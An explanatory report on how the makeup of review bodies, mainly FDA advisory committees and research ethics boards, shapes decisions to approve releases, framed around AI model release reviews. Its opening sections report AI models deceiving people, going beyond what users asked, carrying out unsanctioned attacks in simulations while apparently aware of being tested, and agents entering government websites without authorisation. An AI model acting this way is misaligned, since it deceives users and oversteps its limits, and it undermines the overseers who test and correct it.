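# How the makeup of review bodies shapes decisions to release AI systems

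## What a release review body does and how its makeup can matter

A release review body is a group that decides, or advises on, whether a product, study, launch or AI model may go ahead. Governments use such groups to judge new drugs, universities use them to vet experiments on people, and space agencies use them to review flights before launch. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, also have them. The applicant is the party that wants approval, such as a drug company, a researcher, a launch programme or a model's own developers. The outcome depends on the evidence and may also depend on who the body's members are, who pays them, how many yes votes approval requires and who can overrule them.

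On September 28, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI held the model back because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and the company had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Much of what made the model useful also made it risky, so someone had to decide whether to release it.

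### Two kinds of error

Reviewers can make two kinds of error: false approvals, which let through something they should have stopped, and false rejections, which stop or delay something they should have approved.

People often discover a false approval through the harm it causes. A false rejection is much harder to detect, because nobody finds out what the withheld drug or model would have done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, judged that OpenAI's decision was probably correct. The visible harm was commercial, as some users promised to switch to models from its rival Anthropic and the news broke just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Outsiders would find it very hard to establish whether the public also lost a safe and useful tool.

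False approvals can also be hard to identify. GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson noted that the model often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation. Whether its release was a false approval depends on how much simulated misconduct is too much, and reviewers can disagree about that in good faith. An approval can also turn out to be wrong even though the reasoning behind it was sound, as when a panel approves a drug on good evidence and learns of a rare side effect five years later.

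Members who agree on every fact can still vote differently because they weigh false approvals and false rejections differently. Let *p* be the probability that the system under review is unsafe, *A* the loss from a false approval and *R* the loss from a false rejection. The expected loss is *pA* for approving and (1 − *p*)*R* for rejecting, so approval is better only when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). A member who thinks a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection will approve anything with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe. For a member who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If both agree that a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the first will approve it and the second will reject it, even if neither is biased. Changing the members can therefore change what the group knows or how it weighs the errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the vote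 count alone.

Nor does a high rate of approval show that a body is biased. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applications are safe enough. A body that makes no mistakes approves 80. Another body wrongly rejects 8 of the safe ones and wrongly approves 8 of the 20 unsafe ones, and it also approves 80, though it has let through two fifths of the dangerous applications. More generally, if *s* is the share of applications that are safe, *r* the share of safe ones that the body rejects and *a* the share of unsafe ones that it approves, then

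approval rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

A body that rejects 2% of safe applications (*r*) and approves 5% of unsafe ones (*a*) will approve about 93% of all applications when 95% of them are safe, and about 61% when only 60% are, even though its judgment is equally good in both situations.

A company that expects to be rejected may also withdraw or delay its application, and reviewers may send an application back until it passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as standard in risk management: assess, add protections, assess again, and halt if the risk stays too high. A body that does all its scrutiny before the vote can therefore have the same near-perfect approval record as one that approves applications without scrutiny.

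### Four kinds of body

Most of the usable evidence on makeup comes from outside AI.

**Drug advisory committees** are panels of outside experts, mostly physicians and statisticians, who advise a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new products. Members discuss the data in public and usually vote on set questions, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The votes are on record and the FDA discloses many of the members' financial ties, so researchers can compare the two.

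**Research ethics boards**, called institutional review boards in the US, review studies on human beings before they begin. US federal rules require at least five members. One must be a lay member, meaning someone who is not a scientist, and one must be unaffiliated, meaning someone with no other connection to the institution whose research the board reviews. The same person can fill both seats. In 2023, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier proposed in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board at an AI company could review individual model releases much as these boards review studies.

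Launch reviews bring together a space programme's managers, engineers and contractors to decide whether a vehicle is ready to fly. Nearly all of them, including the engineers who have doubts, work in some capacity for the programme seeking approval. The night before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, engineers at a contractor advised against launching in the cold, and their managers reversed the advice.

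**Groups with an assigned critic** are found mostly in laboratory experiments. Experimenters give a small group a decision to make and tell one member to play devil's advocate, arguing against the favoured option regardless of their own view. They can then compare these groups with others that include a genuine dissenter, who actually holds a different view. The participants are often students, and their decisions are not carried out.

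### What an AI company's review decides

Reviewers at an AI company usually have more to decide than whether to release a system. Ziosi and colleagues write that deployment decisions settle "whether, how, and under what conditions" people can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divided a model's life into three stages. In research, the company contains the model in closed test environments; in internal deployment, staff use it under close monitoring; and in external deployment, the concern is misuse and misbehaviour at scale. A company can limit external release by starting with a restricted group or by offering access only through its own servers.

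Either error can occur at each of these points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from internal use. The company gave a limited number of internal users access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. It built new tests from those failures. In hindsight, the initial decision looks like a false approval, but it was narrow and reversible, and the company learned from it. Approving the model for everyone at once would have exposed many more people to the same failures.

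Reviewers can also approve a release with conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the company's policy, this finding called for stronger safeguards but did not rule out release. Even the rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra was partial, because Jackson reported that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model.

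Reviewers get most of their evidence from the applicant. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, consultation with internal and external experts, and monitoring after release among the inputs to a risk assessment. Some developers arrange part of this material as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the format suits frontier AI, because engineers developed it for mature technologies and it may create a false sense of safety where the dangers are numerous or ill-defined.

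They also find that written criteria leave much undecided. Some companies treat a dangerous capability as a reason to stop a release, and others as a reason to add protections. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. In American aviation, a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies largely set and interpret their own limits. The more interpretation a decision requires, the more the choice of interpreters can presumably affect it.

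### Advice and binding decisions

A review body can be advisory, giving an opinion that others may follow or ignore, or binding, making a decision that stands unless a higher authority has the right to reverse it. FDA committees are advisory. An American research ethics board's rejections are binding, but the institution may still refuse a study that the board approved. AI companies mix the two forms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the process. That committee can halt a release, and its chair has testified that it twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

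This distinction limits what any finding about votes can show. New members may change an advisory body's advice without changing the outcome, because the person who receives the advice had already decided or knows how to discount it. This is visible when a higher authority overrides the body by deciding against its advice. Decision-makers may also fail to consult the body at all. Schuett and colleagues recount how Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a review body can do harm if other teams rely on it and check less carefully, especially when the body has time only for a superficial review.

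### The features of makeup

Members can be divided simply into proponents, who start the review inclined to approve, and critics, who start it inclined to object, whether from interest, role or conviction. An independent member's pay, career and standing do not depend on the applicant or the outcome. Financial ties can make a member less independent, and an exclusive tie, to the applicant and none of its competitors, may affect a member differently from ties across the industry. The usual remedy for a body made up of insiders is to add lay and unaffiliated members, though the insiders may not listen to them.

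A review body's procedure determines how much each member's view counts. The approval threshold is the number or share of yes votes needed to approve a release. If a nine-member panel decides by majority and two members are certain to vote yes, approval needs only three votes from the other seven. When members vote aloud in turn, later voters know how earlier ones voted. A lone objector may sway the group or only annoy it, and the outcome may depend largely on whether the objection is sincere. The burden of proof also matters, because an engineer with doubts has a far easier task when the applicant must show that a launch is safe than when the engineer must show that it is dangerous.

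A review body's decisions also depend on who appoints its members and who can overrule them. The choice of members can end a body before it has reviewed anything. Schuett and colleagues note that Google closed an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid resistance to some of the people it had picked.

### Why comparisons of panels mislead

The main obstacle to learning how a review body's makeup affects its decisions is that someone chooses the members, usually with the work in mind. Suppose that panel members with ties to drug companies vote yes more often than members without. The money may have swayed them. But companies also hire experts who already think well of their products, and that opinion could explain both the tie and the vote. Or the regulator may allow ties mainly in fields where experts are scarce, and drugs in those fields may win approval more often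 regardless of who votes.

Even if ties have no effect on how members vote, a large gap can appear because members with ties and members without them vote on different drugs. Suppose all members vote yes 80% of the time on drugs for rare diseases and 50% of the time on drugs for common ones. If members with ties cast 80 of their 100 votes on drugs for rare diseases, and members without ties cast only 20 of their 100 there, the members with ties will vote yes 74% of the time and the others 56%, a gap of 18 points.

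Researchers can remove part of the problem by comparing members who voted on the same application at the same meeting, since they all faced the same case. They can also follow one person across many meetings to see whether that person votes differently when the applicant is a company they have a tie to. This accounts for members who are lenient in general, but not for an expert who advises the one company whose drug they admire. Members also talk before they vote, so a member with a tie who persuades the others shrinks the difference in votes that researchers are trying to measure.

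Evidence on how makeup affects decisions varies in strength. The strongest would come from real bodies that use a lottery to decide who sits on which panel or which panel gets which file, so that only chance separates the groups. People who appoint panels rarely agree to this because they want particular expertise. The next best is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the membership for reasons unrelated to the cases. For example, a new conflict-of-interest rule might remove certain members from a fixed date. The researcher must then argue that nothing else changed on that date. This can be hard because a drug regulator that tightens its conflict rules may also be getting stricter about drugs. Plain correlations are weaker still, because a statistician can adjust only for differences between cases that someone recorded.

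Laboratory studies do not fit neatly on this scale. Because experimenters assign people to groups at random, the studies provide strong evidence about cause, often stronger than any from the field. But a student who argues against an imaginary investment for half an hour does not risk a salary, career or friendship. Such a study can show that a mechanism exists but gives little evidence of how large its effect is in a real review. Mathematical models are even further removed from real reviews, since they show what follows from assumptions that have to be checked elsewhere.

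A randomised study of votes can also leave open the most important question, which is whether a panel's makeup improves its decisions. If including critics leads to more rejections, the panel has become stricter, but researchers need a later measure, such as a drug withdrawal, an injury or a failed flight, to tell whether it has become more accurate.

Single cases are the weakest evidence of cause, although they often contain the most detail about what people said and did. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that an AI company can hold back a model to its own disadvantage, and the makeup of its reviewers may have contributed. But NPR also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, that its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown, and that AI executives were due to meet President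 Trump the next day. Any of these could have led a quite different group of reviewers to the same decision.

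## Members with financial ties to the applicant

Financial ties are among the easiest features of a panel's makeup to study because the votes and ties of FDA advisory committee members are on the public record. But researchers can only observe members whom the FDA allowed to vote, so their findings depend on how the agency screens members.

### How the FDA screens committee members

Committee members count as temporary government employees. Federal law generally bars them from a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting they fill in a form listing investments, jobs, grants, consulting work and other links to the companies concerned.

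According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, if FDA staff find that a member has a conflict of interest, they either exclude the member or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's service, or if the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. Staff also look for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone who stands to gain from the decision. The FDA can authorise a member to take part despite such an issue, and it does not publish these authorisations.

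The FDA now rarely grants waivers. The two committees that review opioids met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members, who sat out 15 times because of a conflict. The FDA granted one waiver, to someone who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, more than any other drug committee.

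The process relies on members' honesty. FDA officials told GAO that they do not check the forms against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. Outsiders also cannot see which financial ties the agency considers disqualifying. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. The FDA published step-by-step criteria in 2008 but withdrew them in 2019, and had not replaced them by March 2026.

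### What the voting studies found

For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial tie at 73% of them. To study votes, the researchers picked one question from each of the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. They compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting, then pooled the results. They left out meetings with unanimous votes because the two groups could not differ.

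The result is a relative risk, which is the probability of a yes vote among members with ties divided by the probability among members without ties. A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with ties were 10% more likely to vote yes.

Three years later a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, repeated the analysis under contract to the FDA. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added committees on biological products and medical devices and extended the period to early 2008. Of its 172 meetings, 74 came from the earlier study, so the two sets of results overlap. The table gives the relative risk of a yes vote, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

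| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the applicant | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Neither team found that members with a tie to the applicant favoured its product. Members with a tie to a competitor seemed to favour the applicant's product, apparently against their own interest. In the larger sample, the relative risk for this group was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, but a second test still showed the pattern. These members cast 95 yes votes, compared with the roughly 82 expected if they had voted like their colleagues.

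The FDA took the earlier results as evidence that financial ties were not biasing votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may indicate that a member thinks well of the industry. They also had only 11 usable meetings where a member had ties to the applicant, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Ackerley and colleagues treated all ties alike, whatever their size or kind, and counted members with ties to both the applicant and a competitor in both groups. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated these members from those tied to only one side. Her data covered 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the applicant were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. For members with ties to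 both sides, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant. For members who served on advisory boards solely for the applicant, it was 4.97.

An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes vote in two groups, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A ratio of 4.97 therefore does not mean that these members were five times as likely to vote yes. Suppose that members without ties vote yes 52% of the time, which is the overall rate that The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives for Pham-Kanter's data. Their odds are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 4.97 gives odds of about 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises the 52% to about 62%, and one of 1.16 raises it to about 56%. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting rate. If 90% of members without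 ties favour a drug, an odds ratio of 4.97 raises the probability only to 98%.

The estimates are also imprecise. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15 for the advisory-board result. From the same 52% starting point, that range corresponds to voting yes anywhere from under two thirds of the time to well over 90%. For ties to both sides, the interval is about 0.8 to 1.8. This includes 1.49, the estimate for exclusive ties, so ties to both sides could matter just as much.

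Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), another large study, covered 5,719 votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. Experts with financial ties voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without ties 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had affiliations of their own. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, while the Searle institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Lurie and the Searle researchers disagreed about policy, but both found at most a weak link between votes and ties in general. Lurie still called the relationship "small" in testimony for another consumer group, CSPI (2024). In 2026, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory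 Committees* and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

### Why members with ties may vote differently

The simplest explanation for Pham-Kanter's advisory-board result is that working for the company swayed its advisers. The company could also have hired doctors who already believed in its drug, or the advisers may have known more than the rest of the panel. For example, someone who has spent two years advising on a drug's trials may have seen benefits that are hard to find in the application file.

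Pham-Kanter detected no lean towards approval among members with ties to several companies. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release on her study from The Milbank Quarterly, reports that members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely to vote for the applicant than members with no ties. These results are some evidence against the idea that ties merely mark people who are friendly to the industry, because members with several ties should then lean towards approval at least as much as members with one. They are also evidence against the idea that any payment from an applicant buys a vote. Companies may still hire people who admire one particular product.

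A member with $30,000 of stock might also gain very little from a yes vote. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies involved. Share prices do not capture the interest of a member who advises the company, whose future fees may depend on staying on good terms with it.

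For someone choosing a panel, it may not matter much whether a member already favored the company or came to favor it because of the financial tie, since the member is a proponent either way. It does matter whether the member knows more than the other panelists, because excluding someone with superior knowledge could make the panel's decisions worse.

### Ties among speakers and patient representatives

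People who speak in the public session of each meeting may also have ties. The FDA encourages them to disclose their financial interests but does not require it. The evidence on these speakers is much more consistent than the evidence on members. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with ties were more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a later study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023. According to PharmaVoice, speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of 1,481 testimonies, and 82% of testimonies supported approval. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support it. If that is a relative difference, about 87% of them supported approval, compared with 78% of the others. The odds ratio would then be about 1.8, a clear association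 but weaker than in the earlier studies.

An obvious explanation is selection, since a company that pays for a patient's flight will presumably choose someone who did well on the drug. Almost half of the speakers were patients or caregivers. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which applicants had flown speakers to meetings. The testimony may be sincere and still mislead the panel about how patients fare. The later study did not measure its effect on decisions, so whether it changes votes is unknown.

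Voting members can also have indirect ties to the applicant. FDA drug committees normally include a consumer representative and a patient representative. Many of these representatives are active in advocacy groups. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group took money from the applicant itself. Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting, and even when they did, the public could not learn there who the donors were.

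The Searle institute, which looked only at disclosed ties, found that they were associated with larger gaps in approval votes among patient and consumer representatives than among experts. Patient representatives with a tie voted for approval 85.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those without one. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69.0% and 55.9%. Both gaps fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If undisclosed ties also sway votes, studies that count members who have them as having no ties will underestimate the difference between the groups.

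### Whether excluding experts costs knowledge

Regulators and drug companies want the same experts. The FDA tends to convene committees for specialised products that few people know well, and companies hire many of those few to run trials or give advice. The Searle institute cites a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said that industry involvement had contributed to their most important work. The head of the FDA's drug centre complained that the limits introduced in 2007 made it hard to fill vacancies. Lurie and colleagues mention a panel that considered the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist, partly because the only one on the committee had a conflict of interest.

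They still thought that the FDA could find enough independent members if it tried harder. Members and voting consultants disclosed ties in 51% of their appearances on the anaesthetics committee but only 10% on the reproductive health committee, and seven of the 16 committees stayed at or below 20%. This shows that some fields have experts without ties, but not that anaesthetics is one of them or that the replacements would be as good.

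Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with ties voted for approval slightly more often under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and less often under a broader one. They also report that after the 2007 law effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose. This is only a rough test, but if the excluded members had been pushing weak drugs through, votes for approval should have fallen. One possible reason for the rise is that less expert members are worse at spotting flaws in an application.

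The result seriously challenges the case for exclusion, but the FDA and the drugs submitted to it may have changed in the same years. More votes for approval might also mean better decisions, if the earlier committees had been too strict.

Golec and Cooper tried to measure quality in another paper, which Gaffney (2015) summarises in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. They used the stock market as a benchmark, reasoning that investors see almost the same evidence as the committee, so a vote that surprises them may be a mistake. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market. This is only mildly reassuring, because investors try to predict the vote and would not be surprised by a bias they had already allowed for. Gaffney also points out that the paper did not track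 which drugs were later recalled over safety.

Ackerley and colleagues note that instead of excluding a member with financial ties, the FDA can grant a limited waiver, which lets the member join the discussion but not vote. The panel keeps the member's expertise, but the member can still persuade the others. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion".

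### Whether committees would have decided differently

Even if financial ties influence individual votes, they may rarely change the result. When Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had ties, no outcome changed. When Ackerley and colleagues did the same, seven of 139 outcomes changed, but six of those changes only created or broke a deadlock. The one full reversal was a 2007 vote on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine. The panel voted 9–6 that its benefits exceeded its risks for young children with no history of wheezing, and without the members with ties the vote would have gone the other way. In the Searle institute's sample, removing everyone with a tie changed five outcomes, three of them in the drug's favour.

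One member's financial tie would rarely change a panel's decision, largely because a single vote seldom decides the outcome. In a panel of 13, if a financial tie raises one member's chance of voting yes by 10 percentage points, it changes that member's vote at one meeting in ten. That change affects the decision only if the other 12 members split evenly. If those 12 voted independently and were each equally likely to vote yes or no, they would split 6–6 about 23% of the time, so the financial tie would decide roughly one meeting in 44. Real panels are much less evenly divided, and nearly half of the meetings in Ackerley and colleagues' recount were unanimous.

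Ties can matter far more when many members have them and the panel is split. Lurie and colleagues note that at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the period of their study, and their voting analysis would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classified it as a general discussion. This is a single case, known because it was so striking, but it shows that the recounts can miss important decisions.

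The recounts also assume that the other members would have voted the same way without their conflicted colleagues, so they miss any votes those colleagues swayed. They also leave the removed members' seats empty, though the FDA would probably have filled them. Both studies looked for wider influence by testing whether panels with a larger share of conflicted members were more favourable to the product, and neither found a statistically significant relationship. That makes a large effect on other members less likely, but panels differ in too many other ways to rule one out.

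### An analogy with AI companies

An employee who reviews a model for the company that built it has the equivalent of an exclusive tie, because their salary and any equity come from that one company. The FDA studies include almost nobody in this position, because the agency's rules keep such people out of voting seats. Ackerley and colleagues explain that under the 2008 criteria, a member could qualify for a waiver only if their combined conflicting interests were worth $50,000 or less. The drug industry's representatives on the committees cannot vote, and in April 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove them wherever the law allowed.

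Pham-Kanter's exclusive advisers are the nearest comparison, although a part-time advisory role is a weaker tie than a job. Her odds ratios cannot simply be applied to AI companies, because drug companies do not usually pay advisers to find reasons to stop their products, whereas an AI company may employ safety staff to do that. People who choose such work may also worry more about the technology than their colleagues do. Equity can encourage caution too, since the shares could lose value if a released model caused a disaster. The drug studies cannot show whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to release.

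Excluding people with financial ties is probably harder for an AI company than for the FDA. The FDA can look for another cardiologist, but few people outside an AI company have worked with its model before release. A company that wanted reviewers with no salary or equity at stake would have to bring in outsiders and give them time to learn the system. If it paid them for that work, they would have a financial tie too.

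## Lay and unaffiliated members on research ethics boards

The FDA's drug committees try to exclude experts with conflicts of interest. Research ethics boards must also have lay and unaffiliated members, so their experience shows what effect one or two outsiders can have on a group made up mostly of insiders.

### The US rule

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires research ethics boards to have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one lay member and one unaffiliated member. Anyone with an immediate relative at the institution does not count as unaffiliated. At a full meeting, a majority of the members must be present, including a non-scientist, and a study needs the votes of a majority of those present to be approved.

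Lay and unaffiliated members of research ethics boards have little voting power. On a nine-member board, five members make a quorum and three of them can approve a study, even if the lay member votes no. The board needs a non-scientist present to meet, so a lay member can block a meeting by staying away if no other non-scientist attends, but cannot block a study by voting against it. The unaffiliated member has even less influence because the board can vote without that member present, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) points out. For some low-risk studies, a single experienced member does the review without a meeting.

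For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 people who ran or sat on boards at American research institutions. He writes that non-scientists and outsiders are presumably there to reflect the concerns of potential study participants, and that outsiders should also have fewer conflicts of interest than the institution's employees. Under the regulation, a board's diversity and expertise are also meant "to promote respect for its advice and counsel". The FDA's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also forbade boards drawn entirely from one profession.

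A lay member of a research ethics board may still have ties to the institution. A hospital's own accountant, for example, is a lay member with a salary at stake. An unaffiliated member may also be an expert, such as a scientist from another university. Klitzman thinks that letting one person fill both the lay and unaffiliated seats may go against the rule's intent.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that an unaffiliated member will think like an outsider. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the board of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, to represent the public. He was a retired research scientist who had spent 25 years representing scientists on such boards, and he had once been based at Ochsner. He joined through his own doctor, who headed the board. One of Klitzman's interviewees had administered and then chaired a board. She stayed on as its community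 member while managing the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. A separate rule bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions, so she should not have reviewed her employer's studies. But the membership rule covers only ties to the institution, so a member can satisfy it while drawing a salary from an applicant.

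### What outsiders talk about

The best evidence on what outsiders do comes from recordings of board meetings. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings at large medical research centres and coded the transcripts. Boards assign some members to study an application closely before the meeting. Community members, the paper's term for unaffiliated members, were seldom the primary reviewer, and they were less active than other members as second or third reviewers. They played a markedly greater part when they had no assigned role, and then concentrated on what the consent form told participants. When they did review an application, they were more likely than others to raise confidentiality.

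*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that chairs and primary reviewers at eight leading academic medical centres contributed substantially to board discussions, while other members contributed little. A lay or unaffiliated member's influence may therefore depend as much on whether the chair assigns them applications to review as on whether they have a seat. Some of the boards in Klitzman's study made community members primary reviewers, and others had them read only the consent forms.

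In two studies, most lay members saw consent forms as their main work. For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (2003), Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 such members from 11 boards, and 94% said their main contribution was simplifying consent forms. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008) reports a survey at the US National Institutes of Health in which nearly three quarters of the non-scientists considered the consent form their primary duty.

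The members in Sengupta and Lo's study mostly reported positive experiences, but 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education, according to Klitzman's summary. They had served for an average of more than eight years. Klitzman suspects that many others leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed, and a survey of sitting members would miss them. Sengupta told Relias Media, in *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, that it was up to chairs to change a culture in which lay members feel like "just an editor for consent forms".

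Outsiders may not have different priorities from other board members. Rothstein and Phuong (2007) asked nurses, physicians and unaffiliated members which ethical issues mattered most to them. Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations* reports that nurses rated such issues above the average for all members, while physicians consistently rated them below it. Unaffiliated members answered much like the administrators and pharmacists. According to Klitzman, they were less likely than the other groups surveyed to list confidentiality as a concern, which fits poorly with what Lidz and colleagues heard in meetings. However, the survey measured attitudes, whereas Lidz and colleagues recorded speech. Outsiders may also raise confidentiality because they can discuss it without scientific training, whether or not they care about it more than their colleagues do.

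So if the aim is to add critics, a member's profession may matter more than their employer. But boards rated nurses among their least influential members, and the nurses agreed. Rothstein proposed adding more nurses and limiting the number of physicians. Larson told the same publication, in *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, that a lone nurse needs a lot of bravery to speak up among powerful researchers. Lay members may also find it easier to speak up if there are more of them. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* describes recommendations by two national bodies that at least a quarter of a board's members come from the public. On a board of 12, that would mean at least three people, where the law requires one.

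Lay members can comment usefully on the consent form because it is the one document in the file written for people like them. An AI company's release review may contain nothing similar, since most of the evidence is technical and many of the people a model could harm never sign anything. A lay reviewer there might have less to say, unless the company asked about something a non-specialist can judge, such as whether its public description of the risks is clear.

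### Refusals and required changes

Ethics boards rarely refuse a study outright. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1984 study by Chlebowski, who followed one teaching hospital's board for a year. Of 168 new applications, the board approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, deferred 8% and refused none. Applicants resubmitted nine of the 13 deferred studies and won approval. They dropped the other four, so about 2% of the applications never went ahead. In a 1987 survey by Cleary, heads of political science departments reported 159 projects cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied.

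Boards influence many projects by asking for changes. A board can prevent a false approval without rejecting a project, for example by making the researcher drop a dangerous procedure. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) studied boards at 61 institutions and found that in 1974–75 they changed half of all projects or asked for more information about them. The largest share of the changes concerned consent forms and procedures, the subject on which lay members now speak most.

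However, when Gray and colleagues compared the original consent forms with the revised ones, they found no significant difference in average readability or completeness. This weakens the case for valuing lay members mainly as editors of those forms. The finding is half a century old, though. It also covers changes requested by whole boards, so lay members' own suggestions may have been better than the rest.

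Lay members can sometimes delay a study. At Chlebowski's hospital, their concerns about protecting participants were among the reasons for deferral. One chair told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to community members' opinions when deciding whether to postpone a study or treat the problem as minor, and that an unclear consent form was enough for a postponement. But Chlebowski's board was unanimous in 97% of cases, and under majority rule one more critic's vote would not have changed any of those outcomes. Lay members may have helped produce that unanimity by persuading the others, or they may have gone along with a decision they disliked.

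There is fairly good evidence that outsiders change what a board discusses, since the recordings and the surveys both show this. The evidence that they don't change its decisions is mostly indirect. None of these studies compared the decisions of boards with and without outsiders, and in the US such a comparison is almost impossible because every board must have them. Researchers could still compare boards with one outsider to boards with four, or randomly assign lay members to applications.

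### The same study before different boards

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three applications to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 of them took part. Each application contained serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' summary, the boards reached different judgments and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently find the same faults.

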